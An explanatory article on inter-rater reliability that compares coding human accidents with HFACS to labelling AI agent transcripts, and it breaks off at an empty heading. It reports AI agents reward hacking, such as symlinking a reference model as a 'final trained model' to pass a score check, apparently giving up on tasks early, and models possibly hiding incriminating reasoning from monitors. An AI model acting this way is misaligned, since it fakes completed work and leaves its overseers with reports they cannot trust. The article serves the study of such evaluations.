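# Inter-rater reliability in classifying human incidents and AI agent transcripts

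## What do raters decide when they classify a failure?

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters give the same cases the same labels. It matters wherever people count individual judgements. Accident investigators sort the causes of crashes and hospital mishaps into kinds of human error so that a safety office can spend its money on preventing the most common kind. Evaluators of artificial intelligence now classify the work of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and use other tools. They read the record of an agent's attempt at a task and label it as cheating, deliberate underperformance, an ordinary failure or a clean attempt. The published percentage of runs in which a model cheats is calculated from these labels.

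When accidents are classified, the rater is a person, usually with some safety training, while in AI evaluation it is often another language model. Either way, the rater uses a record of what happened to judge why it happened, and that judgement depends a good deal on what the pilot, nurse or agent was trying to do.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Accident investigators take much of their vocabulary from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts errors by intention. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but their actions did not go as planned, they made a slip (doing something other than what they meant) or a lapse (forgetting a step or an intention). If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the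 plan was at fault, and Reason calls this a mistake.

The chapter gives a hospital example of each. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust it, because they don't know that kidney patients need an adjustment, has made a knowledge-based mistake. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, adds violations, the remaining item on Reason's list of unsafe acts. A violation is a departure from established rules, and in the scheme Ergai studied it is always deliberate.

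Suppose a chart shows only that a kidney patient got the full dose. The prescriber may have meant to reduce it but written the usual figure out of habit (a slip), or meant to come back to it and forgotten (a lapse). Or the prescriber may not have known that the dose needed adjusting (a mistake), or may have known the hospital's rule and skipped the calculation to save time (a violation). The chart entry and the harm are the same in all four cases, so a rater has to infer what the prescriber had in mind from whatever else is on file. Reason warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a monumental blunder caused a fatal outcome, when the act was often an ordinary absent-minded slip.

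### HFACS and its two steps

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, is the best-studied attempt to turn Reason's ideas into categories that an investigator can use. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, complained that the theory never defined the holes, so they defined them, working at first from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. The later standard version, which adds two environmental categories, has 19 categories in 4 tiers.

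| Tier | Categories |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management (communication and coordination); personal readiness |
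| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |

Reason's distinctions remain mainly in the last row. Skill-based errors include most slips and lapses, such as forgetting a checklist item. Decision errors are roughly Reason's mistakes. Shappell and Wiegmann call them "honest mistakes", made by people who meant well but lacked the knowledge or chose poorly. Perceptual errors are wrong responses to poor or misleading sensory input, as when a pilot flying over dark terrain believes the aircraft is higher than it is.

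Raters distinguish violations from errors by whether the person broke the rules deliberately. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) defines errors as authorised behaviour that misses its desired outcome, and violations as wilful disregard of the rules. *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings* (Cohen, 2017) gives a blunter test, which is whether the person knew the rule and chose not to follow it. Violations are then divided into routine ones, which are habitual and tolerated by management, like driving a few miles an hour over the limit, and exceptional ones, which are out of character and condoned by nobody. Because this division doesn't depend on severity, the rater needs to know the person's habits and the supervisor's attitude.

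Applying HFACS to a report takes two steps. The rater first finds the causal factors, meaning the separate acts and conditions that contributed to the accident, and then assigns each to a category. The first step is easy to overlook, but raters who agree about every category could still produce different codings if they find different factors. In 1972 an airliner flew into the Florida Everglades at night while its crew worked on a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had been disconnected by accident, and nobody was watching the altitude. One rater might list only the crew's fixation on the light. Another might list the accidental disconnection, the fixation, and the captain's failure to make sure that someone was flying the aircraft. The disconnection and the fixation are probably skill-based errors, while the failure to divide up the work belongs a tier higher, under crew resource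 management. Shappell and Wiegmann use a burnt-out light to illustrate both categories.

Many agreement studies leave out the first step. Burnham (2017), a letter from the US Air Force Safety Center, disputed the reliability of HFACS. In a reply printed with the letter, Shappell wrote that analysts had typically applied the system after an investigation, to causal factors already on file. Shappell also listed the two-step task as one possible explanation for the mixed results in the literature. A study like Ergai, which gave 125 raters 95 already identified causal factors to classify, measures agreement only on the second step.

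### Agent transcripts and their labels

For AI agents, the equivalent of an accident report is the transcript, which records the agent's messages, tool calls and outputs and, when available, its written reasoning. Transcripts are long and evaluations produce thousands of them, so evaluators often have a model grader, a language model instructed to label transcripts, read them first.

Raters mostly choose among three labels. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend and would reject. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives numerical rewards for success, but evaluators now use it for cheating on tasks generally. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. An honest error is a failure caused by lack of skill or a mistaken belief, without intent to cheat or mislead, so it covers slips, lapses and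 mistakes.

The definition of reward hacking mentions only the task setters' intentions, but in practice raters also care about the agent's. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a grader instructed to look for cheating and to estimate how likely it was that the agent cheated intentionally rather than accidentally. One task allowed only a small subset of the operations in a programming library, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its tally because it could not tell whether the models were breaking the rule as a learned strategy or "simply forgot" it. In Reason's terms, the first would be a violation and the second a lapse.

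A programming task produced the opposite difficulty. Agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, though it conceded that it was unclear whether the attempts were cheating.

Sandbagging depends even more on intent, because without intent it is just poor performance. One agent abandoned a machine-learning task with about half of its token allowance unused. It cited computational limits, although people and other models had shown that the task was feasible. METR classifies such runs as sandbagging-like behaviour but cautions that an agent may give up for benign reasons.

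Raters look for signs that the agent correctly identified what the user wanted but acted against it. They can mostly do this without deciding whether a language model has intentions in the sense that a pilot does.

### One transcript, three readings

A case from MALT, METR's published collection of labelled transcripts, shows how much a rater has to know. The agent's task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The agent wrote a script that put a symbolic link (a file-system pointer) to an existing model where the newly trained one belonged. Its comment reads: "Symlink the reference model as our final trained model, guaranteeing minimal diff". METR labelled this reward hacking, noting that the agent clearly still needed to train the model and chose to cheat by linking the base model, the model as it was before fine-tuning.

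The task's scoring gives the agent a reason to copy the reference model. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same task, the score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds. A solution is valid if its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) differ from those of the reference model by less than 5.3 in total. A copy of the reference model differs by zero and takes almost no time to produce. A careful rater would check which model the link pointed to, because the agent's comment refers to the reference model but METR's note refers to the base model, and only a copy of the reference model is certain to pass.

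At least three readings fit the act itself:

- **A hack.** The agent understood that the user wanted faster training and supplied a fake.
- **A misreading of the task.** The agent took the scoring rule for the whole assignment, so that any quick way of producing weights within the limit was fair. Reason would call this a mistake, since the actions went to plan and the plan was wrong.
- **An error of execution.** The agent put the link in as a stand-in while testing something else and forgot to remove it, which is a lapse.

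To choose between them, a rater needs the exact wording of the task, an understanding of the score, and a check on whether the link survived into the final submission. It would also help to know whether the agent told the user. A rater can look all of this up, but has to infer what the agent thought the user wanted. The comment makes a lapse much less likely, since "final" is an odd word for a placeholder. It is weaker evidence against a misreading, because "Guaranteeing minimal diff" shows that the agent was aiming at the weight check, which both a cheat and a very literal reader of the instructions would do.

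Evidence from outside the transcript favours the hack explanation. The LessWrong experiment ran OpenAI's model o3 on this task ten times, and a model grader marked all ten runs as violations. The experimenter then told the agent that it could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own. The hacking continued as before, which is hard to explain as a misreading. Warning the agent that cheating would mean disqualification cut the hacks to three in ten, even though the warning contained no new information about the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans on another task fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were in line with what users wanted. These samples are small, and evidence of what o3 tends to do is weaker than evidence of what happened in one particular run. Still,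 the hack looks by far the most likely of the three explanations.

How much the agent's understanding matters also depends on the grader's instructions. The grader in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* had to decide whether a run genuinely implemented the intended task logic or bypassed it. The link fails that criterion on any of the three readings. METR's grader had to estimate the probability of intentional cheating, and could reasonably give the misreading a low number. Two graders can therefore both answer "hack" after deciding different things, and they can disagree even when they accept all the same facts.

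### Agreement and correctness

If two raters read the base-model transcript and both call it a hack, that is evidence of inter-rater reliability. If one of them rereads it three months later and calls it a misreading, intra-rater reliability has failed, because the same rater has labeled the same case differently. Researchers measure both with agreement statistics, most of which correct for chance agreement. Validity is whether the label is right. If the link was a leftover placeholder, both raters were wrong the first time, even though they agreed.

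When raters give a case incompatible labels, at most one of the labels can be right, so poor agreement guarantees that some are wrong. But raters who share a bias can agree on the wrong label, so good agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, raters who all assume that fatal crashes are caused by reckless pilots would agree in blaming the pilot even when the cause was something else.

Reliability still comes first in practice. Ergai points out that if different people code the same accident differently, or one person codes it differently at different times, the resulting frequency counts are meaningless, and so are the safety plans based on them. Validity is harder to test because it requires a reference label that researchers treat as correct, usually from an expert or a panel. When the label depends on intent, the expert is often inferring that intent from the same record as the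 other raters.

### What the record contains

An investigator writes an accident report after the event, from wreckage, instruments and interviews, and has already chosen what counts as a cause before a rater reads it. In January 1982 an airliner took off from Washington in icing conditions and crashed into the Potomac River. The captain had repeatedly dismissed the first officer's remarks that the engine instruments looked abnormal. Shappell and Wiegmann note that the crew died and so cannot explain why they acted as they did. They also suspect that pairing that captain with that first officer may have been equally to blame. The official report did not specifically address the pairing, so a rater working from the report alone would have had little basis for coding it.

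A transcript has no such gaps in its record of actions. It lists every command in order, including the one that made the link, and no investigator has selected among them. The agent's reasons are much less certain. OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, though fragments reached the transcripts in the LessWrong experiment, including the remark that "real training is unnecessary for scoring". Visible reasoning may also be incomplete. METR warns that penalising models whenever a monitor catches them hacking could teach them to leave out the incriminating thoughts. It adds that a capable model that deliberately underperforms might look just like a weaker one.

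AI evaluators can give the same agent the same task ten more times with one sentence of the instructions changed, whereas accident investigators cannot repeat the Potomac take-off with a different captain.

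## How is agreement measured, and when does a high figure mislead?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that two raters labelled alike. It does not correct for agreement by chance, which matters most when one label is far more common than the rest. If nearly every transcript is clean, two raters who label nearly all of them "clean" will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither can recognise a hack.

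### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy when there are two raters. It measures how far they got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is percent agreement written as a proportion. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. Suppose one rater calls 30% of transcripts hacks and the other calls 20%. By chance, both would say "hack" on 6% of transcripts (0.3 × 0.2) and "clean" on 56% (0.7 × 0.8), so $P_e$ is 0.62. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse than chance.

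The other coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa works with any number of raters, provided every case gets the same number of labels. For each case it finds the share of rater pairs that agree (if three raters split two to one, one pair in three agrees), then averages these shares. To estimate chance agreement, it pools the labels from all the raters and assumes that each rater picks at random from that pool.

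Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels and reassigned them. Alpha allows missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a small difference between labels as less disagreement than a large one. When two raters label every case, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but not identical, because kappa keeps each rater's label frequencies separate and alpha pools them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, nevertheless describes the two as equivalent in this case.

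Free-marginal kappa uses Cohen's formula but assumes that a guessing rater picks every label equally often, so chance agreement, $P_e$, is one divided by the number of labels. A different Cohen, whose thesis applied HFACS in hospitals, reserves this kappa for raters who don't know how many cases belong in each category. Chance agreement is 50% with two labels but about 5% with the 19 HFACS categories, where the correction is therefore very small.

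Some HFACS studies use the within-group index, $r_{wg}$, which comes from organisational psychology. It takes one item at a time and compares the variance of the raters' answers with the variance that uniformly random answers would produce:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{random}}$$

For a code that raters either tick or leave blank, the random variance is 0.25. If one rater in ten ticks it, the observed variance is 0.1 and the index is 0.6. If nobody ticks it, the index is 1, its maximum. A long list of unused codes can therefore raise the average considerably. In O'Connor's work on the US military version of HFACS, much of the agreement was on codes that raters had left blank.

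### Thresholds

Researchers usually describe these numbers using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff recommends a stricter standard of relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and not using data below that. Incident-coding studies often set a minimum of 70% for percent agreement.

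These thresholds are all conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong label. Landis and Koch conceded that their divisions were arbitrary. A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on their scale but unusable on Krippendorff's. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several model graders to confirm failures in language models, calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. "Substantial agreement" is therefore hard to interpret without the coefficient and the underlying labels.

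### When the behaviour is rare

Two raters read the same 1,000 transcripts to look for reward hacking. Each flags 20 transcripts, 10 of which the other also flags.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Two raters who each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts and give the same label to 980 have 98% agreement. But because each rater leaves 98% of transcripts unflagged, their expected agreement by chance alone is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, or about 96%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

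The drop comes from disagreement about flagged transcripts, which positive agreement measures. It divides twice the number of joint flags by the sum of both raters' flags, which gives 2 × 10 / (20 + 20), or 50%. Each rater called clean half of the transcripts that the other called hacks. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the unflagged transcripts, 2 × 970 / (980 + 980), or 99%. The 98% headline figure is high because almost all of the agreement is on transcripts that neither rater flagged.

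Now suppose half the transcripts are hacks. Each rater flags 500, and they still disagree on 20. Percent agreement is again 98%, but chance agreement has fallen to 50% and kappa is 0.96. The table below adds a worse case, in which each rater flags 20 transcripts but they never flag the same one. It also includes AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for data in which one label is much more common than the other. AC1's correction for chance agreement shrinks as this imbalance grows.

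| Measure | 20 flags each, 10 shared | 20 flags each, none shared | 500 flags each, 490 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 0% | 98% |
| Negative agreement | 99% | 98% | 98% |

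Statisticians call this the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, traces it to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti and counts it among kappa's well-documented deficiencies. Some AI evaluators have responded by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and reports percent agreement, AC1 and PABAK instead. (PABAK is free-marginal kappa under another name when there are two labels.)

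AC1 is a poor choice for rare misbehaviour. The middle column describes two raters who never agree on which transcript contains a hack, yet their AC1 is 0.96. Their kappa and positive agreement are both about zero, and the two measures are also close in the first column (0.49 and 50%). When a behaviour is rare and the raters flag it about equally often, kappa roughly measures whether they flag the same cases. The low kappa is hardly a paradox, because that is usually what a reader wants to know.

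Percent agreement can also mislead on less extreme data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model graders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and found that percent agreement was 34 to 41 points above kappa for every grader. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, which suggests that some labels were much more common than others. The paper attributes the gap to balanced labels, but this can't be right, because two equally common labels give chance agreement of only 50%.

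### Two agent benchmarks

Coding agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, such as installing packages or resetting a repository. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used model graders to look for four such problems, and checked the graders against the majority vote of three people on 200 runs. For "environment integrity", meaning unnecessary changes to the system the agent works in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority vote on 98% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01. Gemini 3 Flash, the grader the benchmark went on to use, agreed on 92.5%, with the same kappa. When Gemini 3 Flash judged whether agents had read the right files, it agreed on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85.

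Do and colleagues describe the agreement on environment integrity as strong and attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which lets a few disagreements lower the coefficient sharply. Rarity does have this effect, but "strong" overstates how well the graders did. If the percentages and kappas cover the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits them. In those counts, humans flagged one run, which all three graders being tested missed. Claude flagged 3 other runs, Gemini 14, and DeepSeek-V3.2 51.

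One missed violation is far too little evidence to tell whether a grader is good or bad at the job. But the benchmark relies on Gemini's grading for its finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of system-interaction runs.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work with images, using a language model to play the user. A model grader checked whether this simulated user had behaved plausibly. On 100 conversations, the grader agreed with a human annotator 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.142. Both passed 73 conversations and failed 4. The grader alone failed 17, and the human alone failed 6.

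A grader that passed all 100 conversations unread would have agreed with the human on 90. The actual grader failed 21 conversations and the human failed 10, but only 4 were failed by both, so positive agreement on failures is 2 × 4 / (21 + 10), or 26%. The same counts give a free-marginal kappa of 0.54 and an AC1 of 0.69, so a researcher could describe this grader as anything from nearly useless to substantially reliable by choosing the coefficient. Some of the 17 conversations that only the grader failed may reflect different standards, because the human was told to forgive mild unnaturalness and conversations that ended early.

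Ma and colleagues also attribute the low kappa to the rarity of failures, and argue that the simulated user is reliable enough because it seldom fails. As a check, they removed every conversation in which the grader judged that the simulated user had failed, and found that the ranking of agents held. But the grader had missed six of the ten failures that the human found.

Their grader for the agents' own work did much better. It agreed with the majority of three experts on 86% of the same 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.71. The experts had passed 44 runs and failed 56, so the grader was tested on many of each. The two graders differ by only nine points in percent agreement.

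### Do trained raters guess?

Some researchers who study incident coding think that agreement figures should not be corrected for chance. Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, name correction coefficients as one of three problem areas in measuring agreement on safety taxonomies. Opponents of correction argue that trained coders do not guess. An investigator who codes a forgotten checklist item as a skill-based error has read the report, consulted the definitions and made a decision. If a colleague reaches the same decision, the training was meant to produce that agreement, so opponents see little sense in attributing part of it to luck.

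Communication researchers make a similar complaint in mathematical terms. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng) examines 22 indices, 18 of them adjusted for chance. According to Zhao (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, kappa and alpha rest on the assumption that coders deliberately label at random as much as they can. In the worked example, the 96% chance agreement is what we would expect from two people who read none of the 1,000 transcripts but each flag exactly 20. Real raters who guess probably do so only on the few cases that puzzle them.

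Defenders of the correction reply that it need not describe how anyone behaves. It supplies a baseline, the agreement that two sets of labels would show if they had nothing to do with the cases. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines reliability as the ability to rely on the data, and data are of little use if the labels don't distinguish one case from another. Two conscientious investigators who each classify almost every accident as skill-based error will agree very often without guessing, but a safety office would learn almost nothing from their codes about how its accidents differ. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) accuses Krippendorff of arbitrarily redefining "reliability", which he had once used as a synonym for agreement.

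The critics are right that "chance" is a bad name for the baseline. They are also right that kappa changes with how rare the behaviour is, even when the raters are just as careful. Raters who get a kappa of 0.5 on a sample with 2% hacks are not as good or bad as raters who get 0.5 on a sample with 50% hacks. But percent agreement without a baseline is worse, because it would rank the grader that passed all 100 simulated users without reading the transcripts above the grader that found four of the failures.

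Much of the dispute over how to measure agreement goes away when agreement is counted separately for each code. Incident-coding researchers often use an index of concordance, which divides the number of agreements by the total number of agreements and disagreements. In the worked example, the index for a single code is 10 out of 30, or 33%, when cases that neither rater gave that code are excluded. Positive agreement gives the same information on a different scale, and neither measure relies on assumptions about guessing. Wallace and Ross, in *Taxonomic Output Validity*, prefer to report sensitivity and specificity, which require a reference label.

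Positive agreement also has a weakness, as it doesn't show how much agreement chance alone would produce. Two raters who each flag half of all transcripts at random will reach about 50%, while two who each flag 2% at random will reach about 2%. The 50% in the worked example is far better than chance, but a reader can only tell this from how many transcripts each rater flagged.

### What a study should report

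The remedy is to publish the full table of joint labels. For two raters and two labels, the table has only four numbers, and readers can use them to calculate every two-rater coefficient described here. Ma and colleagues printed theirs, so the weakness of their user grader is easy to see. Do and colleagues printed percentages and kappas, so readers have to work backwards to the single flagged run. When there are more than two labels, the table also shows which ones raters confuse. Raters who mix up reward hacking with honest error have a different problem from raters who can't tell either from a clean run, but the coefficient could be the same in both cases.

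Studies should report positive and negative agreement alongside the table for each label that matters. Several overall coefficients are less helpful because they don't show how many of the flags coincided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together because its labels are imbalanced. Readers can at least see from the comparison that there is a problem, but they can't tell how many flags matched.

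Every figure also needs a confidence interval, and rare behaviour makes these wide. In the worked example, the 95% interval for percent agreement runs from about 97% to 99%, which looks precise. Kappa's interval is much wider, from about 0.30 to 0.68 ("fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale), because the estimate depends on the 30 transcripts that at least one rater flagged. The user grader in *MM-ToolSandBox* caught four of the ten failures the human found, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 17% to 69%. Labelling more conversations at random would narrow that range slowly, since only about one in ten contains a failure.

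## How reliably do trained people apply HFACS?

Published agreement figures for HFACS range from about 35% to 89%. The raters' training explains some of that range, but much depends on how the researchers calculated agreement. Agreement drops as the codes get finer, and it appears far higher when causes that both raters left out count as agreements.

### Small groups of raters

One of the best results comes from *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels* (Li and Harris, 2006), which applied HFACS to 523 accidents in the Republic of China (Taiwan) Air Force. According to Ergai, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded the accidents independently. After ten hours of training, they recorded 1,762 causal factors. Cohen puts their average agreement at 88.8% and their mean kappa at 0.67. A companion paper on the same accidents, *HFACS analysis of ROC air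 force aviation accidents*, reports kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 across the 18 categories in its version of HFACS.

A separate kappa for each category implies that the raters marked every category as present or absent for every accident, so the 88.8% agreement is inflated by categories that neither rater marked. With 523 accidents and 18 categories, the raters made 9,414 such decisions each, and 1,762 factors would make about 19% of them "present". If both raters marked categories as present at roughly that rate, 88.8% overall agreement corresponds to positive agreement of about 70%.

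Studies from the years when Shappell and Wiegmann were developing the system found similar or better agreement. Ergai lists kappas of 0.65 to 0.70 in the first trials on military accidents and 0.93 to 0.95 in later ones. Five raters who coded more than 6,000 causal factors in about 2,500 general aviation accidents (mostly private flying) had an average kappa of 0.72. Ergai thinks the rise in the military trials probably came from sharper definitions. Small teams working closely with the developers may also have picked up unwritten conventions.

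Two studies of military air traffic control found much lower agreement. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) asked 11 Australian air force controllers to code two incident reports with the Australian military's version of HFACS. According to Ergai, they agreed on about 40% of categories. Four staff also recoded five reports at least four months later and matched their own earlier categories only 45% of the time. These raters had to find the causal factors as well as classify them. Ergai cites an estimate by Ross, Wallace and Davies that working from full reports lowers agreement by about 10%, which would explain only a small part of the gap with the Taiwan results.

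In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), Olsen had raters read 14 incident reports and code findings that someone had already extracted, so they didn't have to find the factors themselves. Four raters were air traffic controllers and three were human factors specialists, and all learned the system from a self-paced workbook. The controllers agreed on 36.1% of categories and the specialists on 34.5%. So professional knowledge of human error didn't help, and the difficulty of finding the factors can't explain the low agreement. Cohen plausibly blames thin training, but with seven raters and 14 reports it is hard to separate the effect of training from that of the raters or the material.

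### 125 professionals and 95 statements

Ergai's study is the largest test of the standard 19 categories. Its 125 raters were safety professionals from industries including aviation, mining, medicine and manufacturing who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. Each rater read 95 short statements of cause, five for every category, and picked one category for each statement. They could consult their notes and had no time limit.

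The statements came from real accident files, but Ergai chose and edited them for clarity. Ten graduate students tested them twice, and Ergai rewrote those that too many students got wrong or found ambiguous. The raters had recent training and clearly worded statements, and they did not have to find the causes themselves, so their agreement is probably close to the best that a large group of ordinary users would achieve.

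On average, a pair of raters chose the same tier for 85% of the statements and the same category for 69%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for tiers and 0.67 for categories. Two weeks later, 59 of the raters coded the same statements again. The table gives alpha between raters in the first session and between each returning rater's two sets of answers.

| Level or category | Between raters | Same rater, two weeks apart |
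|---|---|---|
| All tiers | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| All categories | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Routine violation | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Exceptional violation | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Raters who returned to classify the same statements again changed their answer on about 22% of them. Individual raters repeated between 57% and 99% of their earlier answers. Two different raters disagreed on about 31% of the statements, so much of the disagreement seems to come from people wavering between categories rather than from settled differences of opinion. The true rate of wavering may be higher than 22%, because fewer than half of the raters returned, and those who did were probably more motivated than the rest.

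Raters can disagree even when a description is clear. Of the 125 raters who classified the statement "The electrical operator got distracted by an external noise and forgot to take readings", 44% chose skill-based error, 30% chose physical environment and 22% chose adverse mental state. Two raters picked at random would have agreed about a third of the time. Each of these answers fits part of the statement, because forgetting the readings is a skill-based error, the noise is part of the physical environment and the distraction is an adverse mental state. An investigator could have coded all three, but the test allowed only one.

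Ergai counted three statements that combined causes in this way. Leaving them out raised alpha for categories only from 0.67 to 0.68, so they don't account for much of the overall disagreement. Excluding the five raters who most often disagreed with everyone else had the same small effect, so careless raters don't account for much of it either.

On other statements, raters disagreed about how far back to trace the cause. About half classified a statement about a technical worker who lacked the skills for the job as a physical or mental limitation, while 16% chose resource management and 15% inadequate supervision, apparently because they were thinking about whoever had hired or overseen the worker. Ergai attributes this disagreement to raters who coded the background or consequences of an act instead of the statement itself.

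### Errors and violations

The low figures for decision errors (0.46) and skill-based errors (0.56) seem to reflect confusion between the two categories rather than a general inability to judge what an operator was trying to do. In Ergai's breakdown of the answers, raters chose skill-based error an average of 16% of the time on the five statements describing decision errors. A one-line description often doesn't make clear whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

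However, raters rarely confused errors with violations. They assigned the ten statements describing operator violations to one of the three error categories less than 3% of the time, and they called the fifteen error statements operator violations less than 3% of the time. Exceptional violation has a lower alpha than routine violation (0.63 against 0.76) partly because raters also used it when supervisors broke rules, correctly recognizing a violation but putting it in the wrong tier.

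This is encouraging for anyone who has to separate cheating from honest failure, but the statements made the job easy. One describes a construction worker smoking marijuana at work "without knowledge of top management", which settles whether management tolerated it. Even so, only half the raters chose exceptional violation, and many of the rest coded the worker's mental or physical state. Another describes a supervisor encouraging crews to "bend the rules". In both, the writer had already decided that the act was deliberate. Ergai's raters showed that people can recognise a violation when a description includes the intent, which is much easier than inferring intent from a wreck or a log.

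### Adding 147 nanocodes

Some users found the 19 categories too broad to help them choose a remedy. In 2005 the US military services agreed on their own version, DoD-HFACS, which adds 147 finer codes called nanocodes. Under skill-based errors, for example, the investigator can choose "checklist error", "breakdown in visual scan" or one of four others.

*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (O'Connor, 2008) tested the new DoD-HFACS codes on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators training as safety officers. They averaged about seven years' flying experience and had two hours of hands-on practice with the codes. As a graded assignment, 58 of them coded a written summary of a real aeroplane accident and 65 coded one of a helicopter accident. Each could select as many of the 147 codes as seemed to apply.

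O'Connor measured agreement on each code with the within-group index, $r_{wg}$, and treated 0.6 as acceptable. In the aeroplane case, 72% of the codes that most raters rejected met this threshold. Only seven codes were chosen by at least half the raters, and none of them met it. The most popular was "breakdown in visual scan", which 78% of raters chose, for an index of 0.29. In the helicopter case, ten codes were chosen by at least half the raters, and none met the threshold. The closest was inadequate command oversight, which 88% of raters chose, for an index of 0.56.

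The 0.6 threshold, which O'Connor borrowed from Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, is strict for a tick-or-blank code, because $r_{wg}$ reaches 0.6 only when about 89% of raters make the same choice. No popular code passed, but this somewhat overstates the problem, since a code that 78% of aviators ticked independently is hardly a failure.

Positive agreement is a fairer test, and O'Connor's tables contain enough data to estimate it. The average aviator ticked about 16 codes for the aeroplane accident, including about 11 that most of the others left blank. Two aviators picked at random would have agreed on about 86% of the 147 codes, but their positive agreement would have been only about 35%. For the helicopter accident, the figures are about 87% and 46%. So even without the harsh threshold, the raters disagreed badly about what caused the accidents.

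Raters can easily agree on which causes were absent. If weather, technical failure and medical conditions clearly played no part, O'Connor notes, a rater can dismiss 35 nanocodes at once. Choosing among the codes that might apply is harder, and some of these overlap. The official definition of "complacency" includes an "attitude of overconfidence", although "overconfidence" is a separate code. In categories where raters often chose one code, they tended to agree less about rejecting the others, which fits O'Connor's view that they were choosing among near-synonyms. O'Connor thought at least a third of the codes could be removed.

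The aviators' lists were more incomplete than wrong. Two psychologists with experience of accident investigation had agreed on a reference list of 26 codes for the helicopter accident, and the average aviator chose about half of them. The ten codes that most aviators chose all appear to be on the experts' list, so a majority vote would have added no wrong codes but missed 16 correct ones. This assumes the experts were right, which O'Connor could check only by whether they agreed with each other.

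### Officers and mishap boards

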